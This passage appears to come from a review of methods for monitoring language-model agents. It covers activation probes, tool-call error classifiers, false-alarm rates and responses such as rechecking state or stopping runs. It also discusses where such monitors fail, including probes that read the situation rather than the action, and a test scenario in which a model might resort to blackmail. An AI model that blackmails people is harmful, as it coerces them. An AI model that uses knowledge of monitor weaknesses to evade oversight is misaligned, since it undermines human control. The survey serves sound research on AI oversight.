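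Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, tried to judge individual steps. They let a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent finish the task several times from each step, and used the average final reward as the step's reward. To label a step, they compared its reward with those of calibration steps already known to be successful or failing:

*p* = (number of calibration steps at least as unusual + 1) / (number of calibration steps + 1)

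Suppose a step has a reward of 0.2, and only 4 of 99 successful calibration steps have a reward of 0.2 or lower. Its *p* as a successful step is 5/100, or 0.05. If 30 of 99 failing calibration steps have a reward of 0.2 or higher, its *p* as a failing step is 31/100, or 0.31. With a cutoff of 0.1, the step is unusual for a success but not for a failure, so it gets the label "failing". A step that fits both groups, or neither, gets no label.

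This is called conformal labelling. If new steps resemble the calibration steps, the chance of labelling a successful step as failing is at most 10%, and so is the chance of labelling a failing step as successful. This guarantee covers only the labels, so a probe trained on them may make mistakes more often.

The probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulator of simple science experiments, and 50% to 100% accurate on new ones. On ALFWorld they were 60% to 95% accurate. Every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each step had only about 20 test cases. Leaving out the ambiguous steps probably made the task easier than it would be for a real monitor, which has to score every step.

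### Faulty tool calls

A monitor can also judge a tool call after the agent has written it. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that carried out everyday calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index. A call counted as faulty if its tool or arguments didn't match a reference answer. A small classifier judged each call from the model's last-layer activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket.

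The classifier was most accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, at 86.4%. But most calls were correct, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 76% accurate. For Qwen-7B, never raising an alarm would have been more accurate than using the classifier. The table also shows results for resampling, in which the agent writes the same call several times and disagreement between the versions counts as an alarm.

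| Model | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms | Faulty calls the classifier caught | Classifier alarms that were right | Faulty calls resampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% | 44–45% |

Healy and colleagues' classifier caught more faulty calls than resampling on only one of three models, Qwen-7B. They report that it did so on all three, but their figure for the classifier is an average over correct and faulty calls. Resampling was also 94% to 95% accurate and almost never raised a false alarm, though it needs several times as much computation. The classifier's scores may also be too high, because for two of the models the counts cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, including those set aside for training.

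*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could detect kinds of tool-call error they had not been trained on, so the last layer may not be the best one to probe.

### Reading the situation instead of the action

A probe can score well by recognising the kind of situation an agent is in, without detecting what the agent is about to do. Fomin, David and LeVi report three such cases in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They were looking for warnings of harmful behaviour, but an alarm for honest errors could fail in the same way.

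In the first case, a direction in the activations separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUC of 1.000. An alarm based on this direction never went off, even in 342 cases where the model's continuation was unsafe. The direction had captured the difference between the two models, which doesn't depend on what the model does next.

Researchers started an unsafe answer for Llama-3.1-8B and applied probes at the end of that text. The probes identified the subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUC of 0.801, and it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

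The last case examined emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B, using a scenario where the model might resort to blackmail. The emotions were recognisable in the activations. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, so they couldn't have warned of different outcomes. Tests that pushed the activations along unrelated directions, such as ones for cats or weather, also weakened the evidence that the emotion directions had a specific effect.

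Fomin and colleagues propose two tests for a warning probe. It should work on scenarios and actions that it wasn't trained on, and it should do better than directions for unrelated concepts. Their results matter most for attempts to predict an action before the model writes it. The task is easier for Healy and colleagues' classifier because it reads a tool call that the model has already written.

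### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

A probe that correctly detects an error may not show whether the error will matter. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue.

Linear probes distinguished the altered problems from matching unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five models. Among the altered problems alone, the same probes' scores were no better than guessing at predicting where the wrong value had turned a correct final answer into an incorrect one, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53.

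This is good evidence that an error detector doesn't automatically predict failure, but weaker evidence that failure is unpredictable. The probes were trained to give every altered problem a high score, regardless of whether the model went on to get it wrong. The models also got only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems right, and the wrong values lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so there were few failures caused by those values to predict. Under the paper's formula, the comparison group also includes problems that the model got wrong both with and without the altered value.

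The detection result may also depend less on internal processing than it seems. A probe reached an AUC of about 0.91 using word vectors averaged over the whole prompt, before any layer of the model had processed them. Much of the difference was therefore visible in the text.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe trained directly on outcomes avoids the problem that Goel and colleagues found, but it can learn to recognise hard tasks, as the probes on coding agents may have done. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a high AUC comes from differences between tasks.

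In the large datasets studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUC were between runs of different tasks or runs by different models. On one dataset, a predictor that used only the agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUC of 0.945, although it can't distinguish between runs of the same task. When the comparisons were limited to runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

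The predictors included linear probes on the coding agents that Silva and colleagues recorded. Predictors that used the visible record sometimes improved later in a run. They reached 0.65 after 20 turns in one dataset but stayed at chance in another, which had 67,074 runs.

A low score early in a run may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet. An agent that loses track of a file at step 25 may give no sign of it at step 5. An alarm for state errors has to detect a mistake once it exists, which could be much easier than predicting the final outcome from the first few steps. These results don't rule that out, but they make a high AUC over many tasks poor evidence of it.

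None of the favourable studies clearly passes all of these tests:

- *Goal-Drift Probes* comes closest. Its probes worked on new kinds of task, and the method worked on a second model. But new kinds of task also include easy and hard ones, so this doesn't show that the probes can tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task. The probe directions for different kinds of failure were also similar, which fits a general sign of trouble better than a specific lost fact.
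- Kaur and colleagues tested new tasks in ScienceWorld, but apparently with very few cases. A step's reward also depends partly on how hard the task is.
- Healy and colleagues trained on whether each call was faulty, so their results concern detection. They don't show whether the faulty calls made the tasks fail, and all of their agents did similar calculations.
- Ruan and colleagues kept the training and test tasks separate, but their AUC still compares runs of different tasks. The tokens they saved are real savings either way, since giving up on hard tasks also saves tokens.

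### How many alarms would be false

Even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false if errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and makes an error on one of them. If the monitor detects 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good steps, it raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 false ones, so about 31% of its alarms are correct.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of good steps and these errors are independent, a run of 100 good steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance to 10%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of good steps. False alarms may cluster, though, because the same unusual run can set off the monitor repeatedly. Ruan and colleagues give an example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together, the checks pass 98% if they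 stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones.

Even a monitor with a high AUC can fall well short of these rates. If the scores for good and bad steps follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 90% of errors with 2% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.99. With an AUC of 0.89, which is in the range that the goal-drift probes reached on separately collected runs, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would detect only 37% of errors, and about one alarm in six would be right. This comparison is rough because the goal-drift AUC measures predictions about runs, while this example concerns single steps.

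A much larger share of the monitor's alarms can be correct if it scores only commands that could cause serious damage. Suppose 5 of the 100 steps delete or overwrite something, and one of those 5 is the error. The monitor would raise, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss errors in other steps, but many of those may be easy to undo.

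Builders also need enough data to show that the false-alarm rate is low. To establish with 95% confidence that at least 98% of successful runs survive, Ruan and colleagues calculate that a monitor has to leave every one of *n* successful test runs alone, where

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 149

If it wrongly stops even one of those runs, it needs a larger test.

A threshold that works in testing can fail on slightly different text. *Latent Undertow* tested a probe that used a single token to detect hidden malicious instructions. About three ordinary typos per message lowered its detection rate by 12 percentage points, with false alarms held at 1%. Using several tokens largely fixed the problem when the typos were close together, but even the better methods lost about 3.8 points when the typos were spread out.

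### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response does more good than harm. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) used EnvProbe to have agents check the environment again. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents keep a written account of the current state and checked it as the task went on. Goel and colleagues used their probe to trigger three other responses: reminding the agent to recheck its work, regenerating the previous step, and sampling several continuations and using the probe to choose one.

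The tasks and models differed, so the effects aren't directly comparable. In the last three rows, "rescued" means that a wrong final answer became right, and "broken" means that a right one became wrong. All three rows cover the same 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response | Extra cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check the environment again | One step per check | 43% of tracked facts correct at the end of tool tasks, compared with 31% for checks at fixed intervals |
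| Keep and check a written state | About five times as many tokens in total | 38.8% of system faults correctly diagnosed, compared with 24.3% using the full history |
| Give a reminder | Almost none | 0 rescued, 0 broken |
| Regenerate the previous step | One extra generation per alarm | 21 rescued, 16 broken |
| Sample four continuations and choose by probe score | Four extra generations per alarm, and roughly ten times the total computation | 4 rescued, 1 broken |

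Regenerating the previous step gave a larger net gain on these problems than sampling did, 5 compared with 3, but it made far more correct answers wrong. It corrected seven answers and made one wrong when the wrong value had the wrong unit, but corrected two and made four wrong when the error involved a percentage. With Llama-3.1-8B, sampling corrected four answers and made none wrong. These numbers are small, and the comparison doesn't include choosing a continuation at random, so some of the benefit may have come from trying again.

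All 65 problems contained a planted error. In the invented run of 100 steps, about two thirds of alarms would be false, and regenerating a correct step can only leave it correct or break it. If the response fixes an error with probability *r* and breaks a correct step with probability *b*, the expected gain per run is

0.9*r* − 1.98*b*

The response does more good than harm only if it is at least 2.2 times as likely to fix an error as to break a correct step. Listing a folder doesn't change its contents, so a false alarm that triggers a listing wastes only one step.

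### Checking the environment again

Those steps add up, however. EnvProbe doesn't read activations, and its "probes" are lookups in the environment. For each fact in the agent's written record, it adds up four scores between 0 and 1:

priority = importance + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + the agent's stated uncertainty

The method looks up the highest-priority fact if its total score is above a threshold and the agent has lookups left. In the folder example, the location of report.csv might score 0.9 for importance, 1 for relevance, 1 for time since the last check and 0.1 for uncertainty. The total of 3.0 could trigger a lookup even though the agent is confident about the location, while a method based only on uncertainty would skip this check.

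When Song and Cai removed the uncertainty score, the share of correct facts in tool tasks rose from 43% to 49%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They attribute this kind of trade-off to lookups using up steps the agent needed for the task.

EnvProbe helped less in tasks about locations, where objects could move without the agent doing anything. Agents using it ended with 34.1% of facts correct, compared with 30.3% for agents that checked at fixed intervals. In another comparison, agents that never checked got 38.7% right. The comparisons may not be equivalent, because the paper gives two different scores for one of its other methods on these tasks, but they don't show that checking helped.

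In the location tasks, the agent's record became unreliable an average of 2.42 steps before its actions did, which suggests there can be time for an alarm. In tool tasks, the actions broke down first in about half of the runs, because one wrong fact about a tool could make the next action fail. An alarm based on the overall accuracy of the record would have come too late in those runs. An activation probe might help by choosing which fact to look up, but Song and Cai didn't test this.

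### Keeping a written state

Luo and colleagues' system keeps a more elaborate version of the structured records described earlier. The record lists the relevant objects, their states and relations, and what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, another call to the language model checks the updated record for contradictions and compares it with the evidence.

The system also raises an alarm when the agent stops making progress. It calculates

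health = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

The system calculates a health score from three measures, *P*, *S* and *R*. *P* is the share of open questions or unfinished requirements that have stayed unresolved over recent steps, *S* is the share of recent steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the same state recurs. The system calculates one score for open questions and another for unfinished requirements, and uses the lower one. If every requirement is still open and 80% of recent steps made no progress, health is at most 0.2. The response depends on the pattern. For example, if the agent is going round in a cycle, the system rules out one of the repeated moves. Matching the response to the pattern worked better on all four benchmarks than a general instruction to recover.

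Qwen3.7-Plus completed 62.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the full history and 88.8% with a written state and consistency checks. Without the checks it completed 73.9%, so they accounted for more of the gain than writing the state down. The stronger GLM-5.3 improved only from 93.3% to 97.0%, so there is less reason to pay for the extra tokens with that model.

### Changing the activations or stopping the run

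A monitor could also try to correct the agent's activations. At the third step of ScienceWorld tasks, Kaur and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction associated with success. This raised accuracy by 1.1%, while generating several attempts and keeping the best raised it by 2.8%. They tried only one step and one strength, so other choices might work better.

Stopping a run limits the damage from an error, but it also ends runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget to see when stopping early would help an agent solve more tasks. For stopping to help, the predictor needed an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 on runs of the same task, but early predictors achieved only 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to spend tokens on worked better than stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite work by Vasudev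 and colleagues in which a good failure predictor lowered an agent's success rate because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

If a command would delete the only copy of a file, it makes more sense to stop just that command than the whole run. The monitor can hold the command, list the folder, and let the agent continue with the listing in its context.

### Monitoring closed models

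Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so only the companies that run those models could use these probes. Without activations, users can still check the environment, keep a written state or ask the model to write a tool call several times. They can also train a monitor on the agent's visible behaviour. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does this for agents that use websites. To label its training data, it finds the first serious error that the agent didn't correct and treats the steps before it as still on track, so that a good early step isn't labelled bad just because the run failed later.

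Developers using open-weight models can access activations more easily. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running language models, can save the activations of chosen layers while the model runs. They measured savings in tokens but not the delay or expense that reading the activations would add.
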